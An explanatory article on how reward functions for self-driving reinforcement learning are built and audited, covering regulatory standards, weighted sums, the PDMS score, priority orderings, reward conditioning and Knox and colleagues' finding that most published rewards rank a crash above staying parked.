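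Kendall and colleagues acknowledged that the reward had limits. It does not account for the passenger's destination, so a car could earn a high reward by circling a quiet block. The car might also learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain, which means crossing oncoming traffic. As the car improves, the safety driver intervenes less often, so the signal weakens when the remaining mistakes are unusual ones. The researchers expected that driving better than humans would require a more carefully designed reward.

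### Miles per disengagement and miles per collision

For years, regulators collected a version of the same signal. From 2014, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report each year how often safety drivers took control because of a technology failure or other concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls this a disengagement. Dividing distance by disengagements gives a simple score, and data is plentiful. The DMV reported that vehicles with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

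Knox and colleagues point out that the score ignores how difficult the roads were, which version of the software was driving, and how bad the outcome would have been without the takeover. A road test on the Las Vegas Strip in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the raw figures can be misleading. One version of the software drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route by itself, and another, with an added safety filter, drove 6.9 miles out of 8.5, or about 80 per cent in both cases. However, the safety driver twice took over from the first version because of undesired behaviour, while every takeover from the second happened in a zone where the test rules required one.

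California has dropped the measure. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for new regulations in 2026 explains that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must instead report takeovers after a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must also report stuck vehicles, hard braking, and more information on collisions and distance travelled, according to the DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

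These figures may help an inspector decide where to look, but that doesn't make them good rewards. An inspector can check what caused a hard stop, while a training program that penalizes hard stops subtracts points whatever the cause. This encourages a policy to brake gently even when a child runs into the road. Abouelazm and colleagues found such penalties in two published rewards and warned that they could conflict with safety.

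Miles per collision is closer to what people care about, but it counts a scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian as one collision each. Miles per fatality removes that ambiguity, but fatalities are far rarer than collisions. Safety drivers also distort the collision figures. A driver who takes over early prevents crashes, which makes the software look safer but makes its disengagement rate look worse. Knox and colleagues suggest reading the collision and disengagement rates together, but even together they don't measure comfort, delay or whether the car obeys the law.

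Collision rates can still be good evidence about a whole fleet. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which covers 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel and reports 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. That comparison required all those miles, and it would give almost no guidance to a policy learning how much room to give a cyclist on one street.

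### The careful and competent driver

The law states the objective more broadly, in words. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and improving road safety in Great Britain. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes the "careful and competent" standard as the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely. A draft United Nations regulation, which could come into force in early 2027, uses almost the same phrase.

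The Department for Transport published its draft Statement in June 2026. It sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver, which is higher than the average because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Under its ten principles, vehicles should, among other things, obey traffic law, respond to hazards early, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and take particular care around vulnerable people. The consultation closed in September. Parliament still has to approve the final text, which the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the government to present in 2027.

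The standard covers much more of the true objective than a crash count does, but a programmer could not use it as a reward. The department asked for evidence on what careful and competent driving means, but no clear definition emerged. People mostly described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and avoiding harsh braking. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific test for automated lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A programmer would still need to know what such a driver would do in each situation.

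The principles also lack numbers. A car should slow down in the rain, but the draft doesn't specify a speed for a wet street with parked vans on both sides. The designer can't just choose the lowest speed either, because one respondent warned that overcautious self-driving cars might provoke the humans around them to drive aggressively.

The principles also serve a different purpose from a reward. The government will use them to make a yes-or-no decision about whether a type of vehicle may go on the road at all, while a reward has to rank two acceptable drives and, early in training, two terrible ones. Because the principles are about safety, a car that stayed parked would break almost none of them. The department considered including passenger wellbeing but left it to other parts of the regulations.

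A numerical target would have been easier to compute. Respondents suggested requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department decided against this because small trials in Britain would take years to produce enough data, police records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures arrive only after the vehicles are already on the road. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents had also pointed out, in its response to the earlier call for evidence, that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences, because people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

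People also read the same words differently. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, set out a law firm's view that "be considerate around" vulnerable road users is too weak, and that vehicles should have to take active steps to minimise risk, not just seek to minimise it. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association techUK supports the choice of behaviours over numerical targets, but asks for further guidance and wants regulators to apply the principles flexibly and in context. A regulator can reasonably be flexible, but a reward function has to define a score for every case before training starts.

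The United States is no closer to a standard that a computer could apply. In July, the federal government was still developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The California DMV acknowledges that no single safety standard covers automated driving, and requires each manufacturer to explain which standards and methods it used.

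A carmaker could ask experienced driving examiners to score recorded drives against the ten British principles. The score might be quite a good measure, but it would depend on which examiners the company hired, how they interpreted "considerate", and how many points they took off when a cautious car delayed people.

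## Turning driving goals into one number

To write a driving reward by hand, a designer lists the goals, chooses a measurement for each and combines the measurements into one number. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues sorted the terms in published driving rewards into only four categories: safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. But designers measure each of these in several ways, and how they combine the measurements can matter as much as the measurements themselves.

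### Choosing a measurement for each goal

The share-of-route formula for progress assigns the same value to every stretch of road, so the two taxis described by Knox and colleagues receive equal scores, even though one always stops halfway and the other cancels half its trips.

One possible fix is to value partial trips with a curve f(x), where x is the share of the route completed before drop-off. Never setting off gives f(0) = 0, and arriving gives f(1) = 1. The taxi that always stops halfway is then worth f(½), and the taxi that cancels half its trips is worth ½, so preferring the second requires f(½) < ½. Knox and colleagues suspect that passengers are generally worst off when they are far from both the pickup point and the destination, which could put f(½) below zero.

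Suppose f(½) is −0.5. The reward for each step is the change in f, so the car loses half a point on its way to the midpoint and gains one and a half points on the rest of the trip. This makes the more accurate measure of progress harder to learn from, because an untrained policy that rarely gets past the midpoint would usually lose points by setting off, and might learn to stay parked.

Many published rewards use simpler measures such as speed or distance travelled. A car can score well on these while driving away from its destination. Rewards based on straight-line distance to the destination penalise a car that has to drive away from it to reach a bridge. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend distance along the route, which avoids both problems. Other rewards penalise any departure from a target speed, usually based on the speed limit, so they penalise a car for slowing down in fog.

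The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which, like a count of collisions, ignores severity. One published reward multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed on impact. If v is in metres per second, the multiplier is 1.5 at 1 m/s and 100.5 at 10 m/s.

A collision penalty doesn't reward avoiding a near miss. Some designers therefore add a penalty for a short time to collision, which is the gap to the other vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For example, a 20-metre gap closing at 10 m/s gives a time to collision of two seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer this measure to plain distance because a small distance isn't always dangerous, as when two cars queue a metre apart at a red light.

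For comfort, designers usually penalise strong acceleration, sharp steering, or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Nine publications in the review left comfort out. Reward terms for traffic rules mostly cover keeping in lane and obeying the speed limit.

### Adding the terms with weights

The most common way to combine the measurements is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who released CARLA in 2017, trained a policy in it with this reward:

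r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δ means the change since the previous step, d is the distance covered towards the goal, v is speed and c is accumulated collision damage. The terms s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane, respectively.

Every term measures a change, so its total over a drive is the final value minus the starting value. A car that starts and finishes at rest therefore gets a total of zero from the speed term. A car that puts half its width on the pavement loses 1 point but regains it when it returns to the road. Without discounting, it could drive along the pavement for 200 metres with no net penalty from the pavement term. Collision damage never decreases, so the car can't recover the points it loses for that.

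The weights also mean little without their units. Under this formula, 50,000 units of damage cancel one unit of distance, which could be harsh or lenient depending on how much damage one unit represents. Working out how much crash risk the formula accepts requires comparing whole drives. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the policy drove satisfactorily.

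Researchers still use weighted sums. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) reward speed and distance along the lane, penalise distance from the lane centre, and subtract 40 points for a crash or for leaving the road. The speed term adds 0.1 × v/80 at each step, with v in km/h. Without discounting, this term is a second reward for distance, because a car at 40 km/h earns half as much per step as a car at 80 km/h but takes twice as many steps to cover the same stretch.

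The penalty for being off-centre also applies at every step, so a car that has to drive half a lane's width off-centre to pass parked vans loses twice as many points at 20 km/h as at 40 km/h. This term encourages the car to speed up beside them. Li and colleagues presumably didn't intend this, and other terms may outweigh it, but the effect is hard to notice from the list of weights alone.

A weighted sum also sets, for every pair of goals, how much gain on one makes up for a loss on the other. If a crash subtracts 40 points and each metre of progress adds 1, then crashing raises the total when it gains the car 41 more metres. Knox and colleagues note that a sum may be the wrong form for driving if, for example, success means reaching the destination without a collision. The car then has to do both, and doing better at one can't make up for failing at the other.

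### Multiplying, so that one failure cancels the rest

Multiplication can express that kind of requirement, because a zero in any factor makes the whole product zero. PDMS, the score from the NAVSIM benchmark, uses multiplication for its most serious requirements and a weighted average for the rest:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12

NC (no collisions) falls to 0 if the planned path hits another road user. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road surface and 0 if it doesn't. EP (ego progress) compares the car's progress with what a reference planner could safely achieve, on a scale from 0 to 1. TTC is 1 if the time to collision always stays sufficient and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits and 0 otherwise.

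A plan that makes 80 per cent of the achievable progress and has no faults scores 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92. The table compares it with five other invented plans.

| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drive | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Full progress with harsh braking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Full progress with a near miss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
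| Standing still | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Full progress, but leaves the road surface | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hits a cyclist | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The product gives the two worst plans no credit for their progress. It also gives them the same score, although almost anyone would rather the car ran onto a grass verge than hit a cyclist. If every plan fails a veto, the score doesn't show which is least bad. This can also slow early training, when most plans are terrible. Among plans that pass both vetoes, the score still trades the remaining qualities against each other at fixed rates. A near miss with full progress scores the same as not moving, and this equivalence also affects how much crash risk is acceptable under the score.

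PDMS does not measure whether a plan follows the route. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fork where the route requires the car to merge right, but a plan that goes straight on can still get a high score if it is safe and legal. The paper's own set of scores therefore includes one for following the route command. It also adds one for legality, which is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for neither. The paper leaves comfort out of its test of reward models because almost every plan in the data scored 1 for it. Comfort accounts for two of the twelve points in the PDMS average, so those two points do very little to distinguish one plan from another.

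The second version of NAVSIM closes some of these gaps. In its extended score, going the wrong way or running a red light also reduces the product to zero, and the average now includes lane keeping and a second measure of comfort (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*). Someone still had to notice each omission and decide whether the new term should be able to reduce the score to zero or only count toward the average.

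### Pricing everything in money

If every term is measured in money, the designer can add them up without inventing a weight for each. Fuel and repairs already have prices. For other outcomes, Knox and colleagues suggest asking how much people would pay to get or avoid them, and they were surprised by how advanced the research on this already was.

The main example is the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use when a decision involves both money and a risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. The figure adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, so it isn't the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of being killed, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

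A reward could use this figure to compare two routes. Suppose the faster one saves the passenger two minutes, worth about 67 cents at an assumed $20 an hour, but adds a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone. That risk costs $1.16, so the slower route scores higher. If the added risk is only one in 20 million, it costs 58 cents and the faster route scores higher.

Many people object to this kind of trade, and adding up the small amounts helps show why. At $20 an hour, a minute is worth about 33 cents, so a fleet that saved a minute on each of 35 million trips could cause one additional death and still earn a slightly higher total reward. The person killed might be a cyclist who never used the service, but the reward offsets that death with time saved by passengers, who pay the cyclist nothing.

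The figure also comes from tiny risks spread over many people. Someone who would pay $116 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death would not agree to be killed for $11.6 million. When a car is deciding whether to brake for a particular pedestrian, that person's risk may be one in 50, and multiplying $11.6 million by 1/50 assumes that people value large risks at the same rate as tiny ones. Poorer people also can't pay as much for safety. Using a single national figure avoids valuing their lives at less, but the designer would have to take the same care when pricing time, noise and fright.

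The best argument for using money is that every weighted sum already sets exchange rates between goals. If a reward subtracts 1 point for each minute and 1,000 for a collision, avoiding a collision is worth 1,000 minutes, whether or not the designer thought of it that way. Money solves the problem of units fairly well, and it makes the trade-offs easier to check because a regulator can compare a dollar figure with the one used for road building. People who think that no number of saved minutes can justify a death will still object.

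### Putting the goals in order of priority

A designer can rank the goals so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones don't settle the choice. Censi and colleagues proposed a framework for this, called rulebooks, in 2019. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule has a measure of how badly a trajectory violates it. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule for comfort, a trajectory that brakes to avoid a pedestrian is better than one that hits the pedestrian, however uncomfortable the braking. The designer may also leave two rules unranked if neither should override the other.

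A reward can imitate a strict ranking of goals by giving the important ones much larger weights, but enough small gains on lower-ranked goals can still outweigh a loss on the top one. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) instead kept the goals separate during training and ranked safety (not colliding and not leaving the road) first, followed by the risk of a collision, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

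A learned policy has only noisy estimates of what each action will lead to, so two actions almost never have exactly the same estimated safety. If such an order were applied strictly, progress and comfort would almost never count, and the car might stand still to gain a few centimetres of clearance. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore treat actions as tied when they differ by less than a set tolerance.

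The method starts from Implicit Quantile Networks (IQN), which estimate the range of returns an action could lead to, from unlucky to lucky, instead of only the average. For each goal, the method finds the best value that any action achieves at each level of luck. It then scores every action by its average distance from these best values.

Suppose the scaled safety values of one action are −1.6 if things go badly, 0.2 in a typical case and 0.5 if they go well. A second action has values of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The best values for the three cases are −0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, so the first action is 0.4 away from them on average and the second is 0.1 away. With a tolerance of 0.2, the difference of 0.3 rules out the first action, however quick or comfortable it is. If the first action's bad-case value were −1.0 instead, its average distance would be 0.2 and the difference only 0.1, so the two actions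 would tie on safety and the next goal would decide between them.

The team tested this in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. They trained each version three times and tested it at three junctions it hadn't seen in training. The comparison policy used ordinary IQN with a weighted sum of the same goals. Traffic density is the number of active vehicles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Success: weighted sum | Success: priority order | Collisions: weighted sum | Collisions: priority order |
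|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7% | 81.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 67.9% | 47.2% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.4% | 63.7% | 53.8% | 35.3% |

The priority order did better than the weighted sum at every traffic density, and by more in heavier traffic. A larger network trained on the weighted sum succeeded in only 49.8 per cent of runs at full density, so the extra capacity needed to handle five goals doesn't explain the gain. A policy that ranks safety first can still misjudge which action is safe, and the car crashed in more than a third of runs in the heaviest traffic.

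The results also depended heavily on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the success rate at full density was 45.5 per cent, barely better than with the weighted sum. The designer no longer has to choose an exchange rate between comfort and safety, but still has to tune the tolerance, which sets the largest difference in safety to ignore. The tolerance applies to each decision separately, so a car could take many small risks in a row that add up to one nobody would accept.

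One of the other versions used the priority order to choose actions but not to train the networks. It had fewer collisions than the version in the table at all three densities (13.6 per cent instead of 17.5 per cent at the lowest). In the two denser settings, about 4 per cent of its runs also ended without the car arriving, crashing or leaving the road, which hardly ever happened with the table's version. By the team's own ranking, an unfinished run is better than a collision, yet they presented the table's version, which succeeded at least as often, as their best. The differences in collisions are small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't show which version is safer. But even people who rank safety first may judge the result by how often the car arrives.

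### Choosing the weights after training

A designer can also train one policy on many sets of weights, an approach called reward conditioning. At the start of each episode, the training program draws random weights for each simulated car, uses them to calculate that car's reward, and includes them in the policy's observations. The same policy can then learn to drive aggressively when the collision penalty is low and cautiously when it is high. After training, an engineer chooses a driving style by entering the corresponding weights.

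Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used this method in Gigaflow (2025), which trained driving policies by self-play, where the same policy controls many interacting cars. Rowe and colleagues adapted Gigaflow in 2026. Their reward combines 1 point for reaching the goal with terms for safety, traffic rules, comfort and progress. The table lists some of the twelve settings they drew at random, and the values of the "careful driver" they selected for testing.

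| Setting | Range in training | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty, before adding 0.1 × speed | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for running a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for speeding | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for each comfort limit exceeded | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reward per second for moving along the lane | 0 to 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Charge per second of driving time | 0 to 0.00005 | 0.000025 |
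| Distance from the goal that counts as arriving | 2 to 12 m | 5 m |

The other four settings cover alignment with the lane, distance from its centre, reversing, and how far a car may exceed the human driver's top speed.

With speed measured in metres per second, a careful driver who crashes at 10 m/s loses 4 points, four times the reward for arriving. A driver with the lowest collision penalty loses 1 point for the same crash. Time hardly matters for either driver, because even the highest time penalty adds up to a thousandth of a point over a 20-second episode. The careful driver has no speeding penalty, but may not have needed one because the simulator caps each car's speed at the limit.

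Random weights also make the other traffic more varied. A car with a large penalty for crashing has to share the road with cars that have a very small one, and Rowe and colleagues expect this to make the policy more robust. They first spent 25 billion steps training a small policy that received exact positions. They then trained a camera-based policy to copy it and adapted that policy to real camera images, without using human driving as the target for its planned paths.

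On HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real roads, the camera-based policy scored 38.5, while the same type of network trained to imitate human drivers scored 35.7. Their extended NAVSIM scores were 50.1 and 48.3. The best extended NAVSIM score in that comparison was 54.7, from the same type of network with extra training data selected for high scores on that measure.

The careful policy did worse on HUGSIM's hardest level, where other cars actively try to cause crashes, scoring 21.6 against 32.5 for the imitation policy. Rowe and colleagues found in individual runs that the imitation policy tended to escape the hostile cars by driving fast, while their careful policy gave way and often got stuck. Across the whole test, the careful policy collided at an average of 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitation policy. Someone who cares about injuries could reasonably prefer the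 careful policy despite its lower score on the hardest level.

These results support the training method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of reward conditioning, because the team reported no version trained with fixed weights and tested only the careful driver on the benchmarks. The main advantage of reward conditioning is that the operator can change the weights without training a new policy, for example if electricity becomes more expensive or a city wants gentler driving. This works only if the new values are within the range used in training and the reward already has a term for what the operator wants to change. The operator also has to prevent passengers from changing some settings, since someone in a hurry might set the collision penalty to zero.

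### Can one number be enough?

All of these methods except the priority order produce a single number for the agent to maximise. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis proposes that any goal can in principle be expressed this way, since "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out when this is true. The paper represents a goal as preferences between possible histories, such as complete drives, and between gambles over those histories. It proves that some Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, matches these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

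The first condition, completeness, requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or has considered both and is indifferent. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B still does so when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. Continuity requires a break-even point. If arriving is better than staying parked and staying parked is better than crashing, there must be some crash risk at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked.

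The fifth condition concerns time. If the same step comes before two different drives, it may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step, but it can't reverse which is better. The value of a drive then follows a simple rule:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the drive, r(t) is the reward for that step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. If a passenger forgives one hard stop but is furious about a second, their preferences break this condition, because the penalty for a hard stop depends on what happened earlier. The designer can often fix this by including the number of earlier hard stops in the information used to calculate the reward.

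Some sensible ways of stating a driving goal break the other conditions. A strict priority order has no break-even point, since it rejects any added risk of a crash, however small, for a more comfortable ride. Adding a tolerance, so that small differences in safety count as ties, can make the preferences intransitive. Suppose three actions have safety scores of −0.1, −0.25 and −0.4, and the tolerance is 0.2. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third.

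A limit on risk can break independence, because mixing two options with the same third outcome can reverse the preference between them. Suppose a regulator allows at most one crash per million trips, and a company wants its cars to be as quick as possible within that limit. Its cars would crash twice per million trips under a fast policy and never under a slow one, so it has to choose the slow one. Then suppose that half the fleet stays parked whichever policy the company chooses. The fast policy now leads to only one crash per million planned trips, which is within the limit, so the company prefers it. No single reward can fully represent this kind of rule, although regulators often write them.

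In 2021, Abel and colleagues found a very small task that no Markov reward can express. An agent moves between two states and can choose either of two actions in each. Its designer accepts any policy that chooses different actions in the two states and rejects any that chooses the same action in both. A similar driving task would be to keep to the same side at both bends of an empty private road, where the owner doesn't mind which side the car chooses.

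Suppose a reward makes both acceptable policies on this road optimal. Then keeping left is an optimal choice at the first bend and keeping right is an optimal choice at the second, because each is what one of the optimal policies does. A policy that keeps left at the first bend and right at the second is therefore optimal too, although the owner wanted to rule it out. The designer can solve this by having the state record which side the car chose at the first bend and giving a point for choosing the same side at the second.

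A designer can often still use one number in these examples by adding memory to the state or replacing an absolute priority with a very large penalty. A harder problem is that the theorem assumes one consistent set of preferences, and road users don't share one. Suppose the robotaxi waiting to turn across oncoming traffic can go now, wait, or take another route. The passenger prefers those options in that order. The driver behind ranks taking another route first, going second, and waiting last. A cyclist ranks waiting first, taking another route second, and going last.

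If they vote on each pair of options, going beats waiting by two votes to one, waiting beats taking another route, and taking another route beats going. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the votes form a cycle, so no reward can represent the majority's preferences. Before writing a reward, the designer has to settle the disagreement some other way, such as by giving more weight to the person most likely to get hurt.

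## Checking a written reward against human judgement

A designer can test a reward before training a policy by checking whether it ranks drives the way people do. The designer picks a few drives that people would rank the same way, adds up the reward for each, and compares the resulting ranking with the human one. A crash and a drive where the robotaxi stays parked make a suitable pair because hardly anyone would prefer the crash, whereas people disagree about how long a robotaxi should wait for a gap in traffic. Knox and colleagues applied this test to published driving rewards, and most of the rewards failed.

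### An audit of published driving rewards

The audit by Knox and colleagues covers 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They included all 13 they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus six from venues that specialise in driving. They say they chose ten of these arbitrarily for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step length and the events that end an episode. Knox and colleagues got the other nine papers' missing details by writing to the researchers who wrote them.

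They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 publications used shaping |
| Preference order | Drives that the reward and people rank differently | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
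| Risk tolerance | More crash risk than people accept | All 9 rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in trained policies that the reward encourages | One mild case, in a racing game |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | All 10 rewards |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the trained policy does well | All 8 teams that described their process |
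| Incomplete description | Details of the task that the paper leaves out | 9 of 10 papers |

Some of these checks depend heavily on the person applying them. To look for missing attributes, Knox and colleagues assumed that their own list of what matters in driving was complete. They then had to decide, for example, whether penalties for acceleration and time together cover fuel. Redundancy can also be hard to fix. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills penalises a bumper dented in a collision twice, but removing the collision term would leave out injuries to other people, and removing the repair term would leave out ordinary wear.

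The checks on preference order and risk tolerance are less open to dispute because they compare the reward directly with human judgement and require only arithmetic.

### Adding up three drives

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues used the three drives from the opening example, in which the car arrives, crashes halfway, or never leaves its parking place. The table shows Dosovitskiy and colleagues' CARLA reward for each drive, with distance in metres. It assumes a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h at the end of the drive, and a crash that wrecks the car and leaves it entirely in the opposite lane.

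| Term | Arrival | Crash halfway | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Gain in speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Collision damage | 0 | −0.00002 | 0 |
| Overlap with the opposite lane | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Return | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |

According to Knox and colleagues, the damage measure runs from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 points. The car regains that by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Being in the wrong lane subtracts 100,000 times as much, but two metres of progress offsets it. The crash scores more than the parked car whatever the route length, because on a route of L metres the crash scores L/2 + 1 and the parked car scores zero.

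Knox and colleagues could test nine of the ten rewards this way, because in the tenth task the cars could not collide. The crash scored higher than staying parked under seven of the nine.

Some of the seven have penalties that look severe, but in CIRL, a system also trained in CARLA, points for speed can quickly offset them. Its reward subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle and another 100 for every tenth of a second in the opposite lane. It also adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so driving at 60 km/h offsets the collision penalty in under a fifth of a second. Half a kilometre at that speed adds 18,000 points, and a crash and a full second in the opposite lane would reduce that total only to 16,900.

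Another of the seven rewards gives a parked car a much lower return than a car that crashes halfway, about −3,711 compared with about 175. The parked car loses points every second until the time limit for not travelling at the target speed. The designers included a penalty of 50 for a collision, but the same penalty applied to running out of time, so it didn't change the difference between the two returns.

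A reward that fails this check doesn't necessarily train a policy to crash. In the CARLA example, arriving scores 502 points more than crashing, mostly because a crash ends the drive and the car gets no points for the remaining distance. A policy that can avoid the crash therefore scores higher by doing so. The fault matters when the car can't drive safely, for example in thick fog, because setting off would score higher than staying put even if the car were certain to crash halfway.

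### How much crash risk a reward accepts

Two of the nine rewards put the three drives in the right order, but a reward can do that and still favour a policy that crashes on one drive in ten. To find out how much risk a reward accepts, Knox and colleagues calculated its indifference point, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If p is the chance of arriving and 1 − p the chance of crashing halfway, then at that point:

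G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrival) − G(crash))

One of the two rewards comes from Isele and colleagues' work on crossing road junctions. The car gets 1 point for reaching the other side, loses 10 for a collision, and loses 0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing covers about 20 metres and takes four seconds, or 20 steps, so it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that never moves scores −1, because it loses 0.01 for each of the 100 steps until the 20-second time limit.

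p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835

Driving is therefore worthwhile under this reward if the car gets across at least 83.5 per cent of the time. Knox and colleagues converted this success rate into distance per collision to compare it with human drivers. At the indifference point, the car makes 0.835/0.165, or about 5.06, successful crossings for every crash, and the crash comes after half a crossing. The car therefore travels 5.56 crossings of 20 metres, or about 0.11 km, per collision.

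The time limit also affects this result. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view of the junction. With everything else unchanged, the parked car then scores −3, p falls to 0.65, and the reward permits a collision every 47 metres. The designers presumably gave the car more time so that it could be careful, but because waiting loses points, the longer limit means the reward allows more frequent collisions.

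The other reward that passed the ordering check is from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving slowly through crowds. The reward subtracts 0.1 points per tenth of a second and 0.1 for each step with acceleration. A collision subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. Arriving scores −31.42 and staying parked scores −120. Knox and colleagues give p as 0.9617, which corresponds to 1.02 km per collision.

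Their printed return for the crash, −515.71, is what the formula gives for a collision at zero speed, and it doesn't produce p = 0.9617. At their stated average speed, about 1.35 m/s, the crash scores about −2,342, which does produce that p. The mistake seems to be only in the printed return, so the conclusion stands.

Knox and colleagues based the human comparison on police-reported collisions in the United States. They took the age group with the highest crash risk, 16- and 17-year-olds, and multiplied that risk by 37 to estimate the risk when drunk. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, scores driving above parking for a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver of that age. The seven rewards that failed the ordering check score driving above parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

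### How far to trust the comparison

All of this research took place in simulation, where the cars couldn't hurt anyone. One of the nine tasks was a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road-safety standards. They also had to guess some of the route lengths, using 40 metres for LeTS-Drive, based on the size of the map, and 1 km for several others. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, while a simulator may count a light touch. These uncertainties could change the results by a factor of several, which is small compared with a factor of 2,000.

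The decision to ignore discounting matters more. Nearly all the teams discounted future rewards in training, which can make a policy more careful than you would expect from its undiscounted returns. Suppose a car travels at 60 km/h under the CARLA reward, with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second. Each step earns about 1.67 points, and discounting limits the value of all future progress to about 167 points. A collision penalty of 500 would then be about three times the most the car could still gain by driving on. Without discounting, the same penalty would cancel only the points from half of a 1 km drive.

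It still seems right to leave discounting out of an audit of rewards. If a reward is safe only because the learner gives little weight to the future, an engineer who raises the discount factor γ to make the car plan further ahead could also make the car more reckless. The audit is weaker evidence about how the trained cars behaved, because their behaviour also depends on the discount factor and on how well each policy was learned.

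### The penalty that a human crash rate implies

The figures from Knox and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how large a collision penalty would have to be, though their paper doesn't calculate it. If LeTS-Drive's 1.02 km per collision is 2,000 times worse than a drunk teenager's record, the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km per collision. The same driver when sober goes 37 times as far, or about 75,000 km. Both distances are rough because they come from rounded figures. Knox and colleagues treat drunk and sober teenagers as very rough bounds on what American society accepts, because the law forbids drunk driving but allows 16-year-olds to drive.

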